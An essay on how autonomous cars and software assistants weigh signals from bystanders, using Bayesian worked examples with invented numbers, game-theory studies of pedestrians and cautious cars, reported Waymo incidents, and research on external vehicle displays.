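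Briggs and Scheutz separate understanding a request from accepting it. A robot can work out that "Could you deliver the package?" is a request and still decline. They express the last two conditions as a rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts what the speaker wants as a goal if it is obligated to bring it about and is not permitted to leave it undone. Obligations come from the speaker's role. In one example, a supervisor can order most things, but only an administrator can order certain reserved ones. The robot is permitted to refuse anything that might harm a person or the robot itself.

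In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood near an edge. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it refused and explained why. The person repeated the command, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and told it again to walk, and it did.

The promise worked because the safety rule allowed exceptions. The person could control whether they caught the robot, much as an oncoming driver can control whether their car stays still. But the published rules didn't require the robot to check that the person was close enough to catch it. A car that accepted "I will wait" in the same way would need to check that the other car had stopped.

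The role condition determines whether a robot must obey someone, but not what it should learn from them. A pedestrian who shouts that the bridge ahead has collapsed is neither a supervisor nor an administrator, so the example rules don't require the car to stop for her. A developer could still get the right result by having the car treat her shout as evidence of danger. The car would then have grounds to refuse its passenger's instruction to drive on.

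The safety condition is also too broad for traffic. It covers any act that could possibly harm someone, which includes every turn across a road. A car that used this permission whenever it applied would never drive anywhere, so it has to consider how likely the harm is.

### Putting numbers on a headlight flash

Bayes' rule gives a way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. In its simplest form it uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

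posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For a headlight flash, the prior odds are the odds before the flash that the oncoming driver is giving way. The likelihood ratio is the fraction of yielding drivers who flash divided by the fraction of other drivers who flash. A flash raises the odds that the driver is giving way if this ratio is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 30% of oncoming drivers at a certain kind of junction give way, so the prior odds that a driver will give way are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. In town A, a headlight flash usually means "go". Drivers who give way flash 20% of the time and other drivers flash 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 4. In town B, a flash usually means "I am coming" and the percentages are reversed, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25.

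After a flash in town A, the odds are 0.43 × 4, or about 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63. In town B the same flash lowers the probability to 0.10.

Now suppose the oncoming car stops. If 95% of drivers who are giving way have stopped by this point, and only 0.5% of the others have, the likelihood ratio for stopping is 190. Multiplying the odds by 190 raises the probability that the driver is giving way to 0.997 in town A and 0.953 in town B.

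The agent then needs a rule for acting on these probabilities. It should go only if the expected harm is less than the cost of waiting:

probability of a crash × harm of a crash < cost of delay

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, the car can accept a crash risk of up to 0.001. Suppose also that when the car misreads the other driver as giving way and turns, they crash only 5% of the time, because somebody usually brakes.

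| What the car has seen | Town A: chance the driver is giving way | Town A: crash risk | Town B: chance the driver is giving way | Town B: crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.035 | 0.30 | 0.035 |
| A flash | 0.63 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| A flash, then a stop | 0.997 | 0.00015 | 0.953 | 0.0023 |

The risk is low enough only in town A, and only after the other car has stopped, so the flash alone is not enough in either town.

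So far the calculation covers only the oncoming driver. If there is a 2% chance that the stopped car hides a cyclist, and the same 5% chance of hitting the cyclist, that adds 0.001. The total in town A becomes about 0.00115, which is over the limit. As in York, a flash does not reduce this added risk.

The car can reduce that risk itself by moving slowly enough to stop. If edging forward cut the chance of a crash from 5% to 0.5% in both cases, the total would fall to about 0.0001. A crash could still happen, as the collision in *Clarke v Winchurch* shows.

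Most of the confidence comes from the stop. If the car in town A had ignored flashes, the stop alone would have raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.988, which gives a risk of 0.0006. Leaving aside the cyclist, the car would still have turned. In town B, however, taking the flash into account makes the car wait instead of going. On these numbers, knowing what flashes mean locally is most useful where a flash is a warning.

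### Where the calculation can go wrong

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the flash and the stop are independent once the driver's intention is known. That is, among drivers giving way, those who flash are as likely to stop as those who don't flash, and the same is true among drivers not giving way.

Real drivers often break this assumption. A driver who stops to let a pedestrian cross may flash their headlights at the pedestrian. The flash and the stop then both come from the decision to let the pedestrian cross, which has nothing to do with the waiting car. If the waiting car multiplies the ratios, it counts that decision twice.

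In town B the same mistake can make the car too cautious. A driver who flashes to claim priority rarely stops right afterwards, so one who flashes and then stops probably meant something else by the flash. If the flash carries no information once the other car has stopped, the probability in town B is 0.988 instead of 0.953, the crash risk falls to 0.0006, and the car may go. The decision in town B therefore depends entirely on whether the car treats the flash and the stop as independent evidence, and they probably aren't independent.

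Developers can avoid the assumption by comparing how often drivers flash and then stop among those who give way and those who don't. But flashes are rare, and flashes followed by stops are rarer still. A reliable count would take a great many recordings, and surveys about flashes in general can't replace them.

The limit of 0.001 is also far too high for real traffic. If the delay is ten seconds, the limit makes sense only if a crash is no worse than a wait of just under three hours. A fleet that made 10,000 turns a day at that risk would have about ten crashes a day. With a realistic limit, even the 0.00015 in town A would probably be too high, and the car would have to edge forward or wait for a better view.

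Choosing the limit is an ethical decision as well as a technical one. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about an automated car stuck behind a cyclist. The passenger was due at an important meeting, the opposite lane was empty, and double yellow lines prohibited overtaking. The experts consistently put safety first. They were more flexible about the law, and their answers on efficiency and comfort were more mixed. This supports weighting a crash much more heavily than a delay, but it doesn't supply a figure. Twelve of the experts worked in academia and six in industry, so the study can't show what risk the public would accept.

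### Why a signal to stop needs less proof

The same rule explains why an agent should treat "stop" and "go" differently. If a car's limit on crash risk is 0.1%, a signal to go is useful only if it helps bring the risk of driving on down to that limit. A signal to stop needs only to raise the risk above it.

Suppose one in ten people who wave at a car as the resident did at the flood has seen a real danger, and that driving on when the danger is real causes a crash 5% of the time. The risk of a crash is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, which is five times the limit. The car should stop, even though the person has probably not seen a real danger.

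It matters little whether the resident has any authority, because the car stops for the possible danger, as it would if it had detected the water itself. Authority matters more when someone waves the car forward, because only an official can exempt it from waiting at a red light.

An agent should usually be more willing to obey a signal to stop than a signal to go, because stopping usually does less harm. This doesn't apply when stopping is the dangerous choice. A car that has halted on a railway crossing should take a stranger's frantic "go" very seriously. A car in front of a fire engine may need to move, and one on a fast road with a lorry close behind should slow down gradually instead of braking hard. Developers therefore shouldn't program an agent to always obey stop signals. The agent should consider which action would do less harm if the signal turned out to be false.

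A car that has stopped for a bystander's signal can carefully move on once it has looked for the reason and found none. An official's order would still require it to wait.

If a stranger emails to say that an invoice is fraudulent, an assistant can usually hold the payment while its user checks. But if the payment is a house deposit due within the hour, the user could lose the house if the assistant holds it, so the assistant should try to reach her immediately.

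### Will people exploit a cautious machine?

A self-driving car that stops for anyone may get stuck in a crowded city. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) explains this problem using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians today usually give way, even when they have priority, because a crash would hurt them more than the driver, who may be drunk or distracted. If they know that a car will always see them and stop, they can cross whenever they like.

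Millard-Ball imagined city centres in 2050 where driverless cars sit in gridlock while pedestrians wander freely. Planners could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or accept the change and design streets for walking. He seems to favour the second, so pedestrian behaviour that a robotaxi company sees as exploitation could make streets better for everyone on foot.

A little algebra shows how much the argument depends on trust. Suppose waiting costs a pedestrian T, being hit would cost her C, and the car fails to stop with probability q. Crossing costs her q × C on average, so she does better to wait whenever

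q > T / C

If a pedestrian thinks being hit is a million times worse than waiting, a one-in-a-million chance that the car won't stop is enough to keep her on the kerb. Few people would do this sum, and many misjudge small risks, but it suggests that a pedestrian will take advantage of a car by stepping out in front of it only if she is almost certain it will stop.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the problem from the car's side. A car and a pedestrian move along lines of squares toward the same point. On each turn, both simultaneously choose whether to advance one square or two. Each loses a little for every turn that passes and much more in a collision. Neither can steer away, and they can communicate only through speed.

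When a car and a pedestrian can signal only through their positions, the best strategy for both includes a small chance of letting a collision happen. If the car always yielded, the pedestrian would always go first, so the car makes progress only if the pedestrian believes it might not yield. Fox and colleagues suggest that other kinds of signalling could reduce the chance of a collision.

In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), Camara and Fox call deliberate crashes unethical and consider milder ways to discourage people from blocking a car, such as sounding the horn, spraying water, or driving close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable. They note that it is unclear whether doing this to members of the public is legal.

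Penalties like this would be an especially bad response to bystanders' signals, because a person who steps out to warn a car of a crash looks much like one who steps out to annoy it. If the car sprayed both, people would learn not to warn it.

The experiments also leave some doubt about how much deterrence people need. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, they behaved as though avoiding a collision were worth only about three seconds of delay. Camara and Fox think the participants were treating the task as a competition in a safe place. In virtual reality, people facing a simulated car behaved as though avoiding a collision were worth almost any delay. This second result seems closer to how people behave on a real street. If it holds there, ordinary doubt about whether a car will stop may deter most people without any added threat.

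### What has happened on the street

Robotaxis have yielded less readily than was assumed in these models. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a test by Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post, who recorded Waymo's cars driving past him more than a dozen times as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco.

Waymo then deliberately made its cars more forceful. WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", according to Chris Ludwick, a senior director there. He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. One change was that the cars start rolling at crosswalks when a pedestrian has nearly reached the other side. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) notes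 that most human drivers do the same, although it is technically against the rules.

An assertive car can set off promptly when it has priority and nobody is objecting, and still stop when somebody raises a hand. The rolling start is harder to defend, because it leaves less room for a pedestrian who drops something and turns back, and it saves the company perhaps a second or two each time.

Some people exploit the cars' caution, though the reported cases involve harassment more than impatience. KQED reported that in 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes another passenger left helpless while someone vandalised the car.

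Police in Denver believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymo's cars about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). He stops the cars by pulling his Toyota in front of them and setting out traffic cones. The cars treat cones as the edge of a closed area, so a few cones can hold a car in place (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). The district attorney's office said it didn't believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage, but officials are still looking for a way to stop him. Waymo says it had to take the cars out of service and clean them, at a cost of up to $2,000.

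No car should drive at a person standing in front of it, so a more assertive car would not have solved these problems. The Denver cones, however, were a false signal to stop, and a car that treats signals as evidence could eventually recognize the signal as false. Cones are good evidence of roadworks when they stand in a row beside a digger, but not when a man has just put a few down and then thrown eggs. The car should still stop at first, then alert staff and leave by any clear route.

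Harassment also makes waiting riskier when the car has a passenger. A ten-second delay is trivial, but a minute in a stationary car surrounded by hostile strangers may be dangerous, so the car should be readier to reverse or turn away. The limit on how much risk it may impose on the people outside stays the same, because the passenger's fear doesn't make it acceptable to run someone over.

Exploitation is therefore a reason to limit how long a bystander can keep a car stopped, and for police to act against people who abuse the car's caution. It is a weak reason for cars to ignore bystanders. The cars in Denver would have been stuck behind the man's Toyota even if they had ignored every raised hand.

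### Asking a human

Asking for help works best when the situation will last longer than the answer takes. An oncoming driver who has flashed their headlights will probably give up and drive on within a few seconds, so a reply that takes half a minute comes too late. A flooded road or a crash with a volunteer directing traffic around it will still be there, and the car can wait safely while a member of staff looks at the scene.

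Asking a human also helps only if they know something the car doesn't. Remote staff may recognise an unusual gesture or phone the police to ask whether a road is closed. But they generally see the street through the car's own cameras, so they can't see a cyclist who is hidden from the car. If they reply "yes, he's letting you go", the car should update its estimate of what the driver meant but still check for other traffic.

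Staff can also fall behind when many cars request help at once, as happened during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Companies can reduce the load by sharing each answer among cars. If a staff member works out that the man at a junction is a volunteer and the road behind him is blocked, every car approaching that junction can use the information for the next few minutes.

Developers also need to give each car a plan for when no answer comes, because without one it will stay where it is by default. That is fine in a parking bay but not in the middle of a junction, so the car should choose a place to wait before it asks, and move there if it can do so safely.

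Software agents can ask more easily, since an email can usually wait an hour, but they too are limited by what the human knows. A user can say whether she wants a guest to have a file, but she may have no more idea than her assistant whether the email really came from the guest.

### Signalling back

Designers have proposed replacing a human driver's nods and waves with light bars, text displays, crosswalks projected onto the road and robotic eyes. Researchers call these devices *external human–machine interfaces*.

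*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on the subject. It finds broad agreement that any display should use simple visual cues to make the car's intention clear, but continuing disagreement about whether cars need displays at all. The answer partly depends on the method, because virtual-reality studies tend to give clear results in favour of displays, while tests with physical prototypes give more mixed results. Meanwhile, Waymo has tried a display in the dome on its cars' roofs, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself.

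A car's display can do harm if it doesn't match what the car does. Lee and Domeyer describe a German virtual-reality study by Lau and colleagues (2024), in which people met automated vehicles in a space shared by cars and pedestrians. Some vehicles had no display, some had a fixed one showing only that they were automated, and some had a changing one that also showed when they were yielding. People started to cross earliest with the changing display, and they trusted it most.

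The researchers also tested vehicles that did not yield. Three of the 31 participants crossed unsafely when such a vehicle had the changing display, and none did when it had a fixed display or no display. With so few participants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. Even 2% would be alarming on a busy street, where thousands of people might see a faulty display. The participants who trusted the display made the same mistake as a driver who turns because of a flash without checking that the other car has stopped.

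Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), published in 2018 and 2025, offer advice that would prevent some of these errors. Lee and Domeyer summarise it as follows:

- A display should match the vehicle's motion and never contradict it.
- It should not advise other road users what to do, because no designer can account for every situation.
- It should use as few messages as possible, with three as the most.

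ISO takes no position on whether vehicles should have displays, but it advises against telling people what to do. That advice reflects a limit that also applies to a human driver's wave, since the driver can vouch only for their own vehicle.

Movement may communicate an agent's intent better than a display, provided people can see it. Mohammad and colleagues (2024) had an automated car slow down very briefly as a hint to drivers who were deciding whether to overtake. Lee and Domeyer report that the hints did not affect which gaps drivers accepted or how quickly they responded, perhaps because the drivers couldn't perceive them in the simulator. A car that is yielding should therefore brake early and firmly enough for the change to be obvious.

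The timing of a display also matters. In a Japanese simulator study by Gwak and colleagues (2025), drivers met a group of automated lorries joining a motorway. A display identifying the lorries as automated led to more abrupt lane changes and other risky behaviour when it appeared just as the merge began. When it appeared 300 metres earlier, drivers found the lorries easier to avoid, and safety did not decline.

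A driverless car that has accepted or declined an invitation should make its choice clear while the other person can still respond. If it has displayed "Waiting" and then has to move, for example to let an ambulance through, it should stay still until any pedestrian is out of its path, because someone who read the message may have looked away and not seen it go off.
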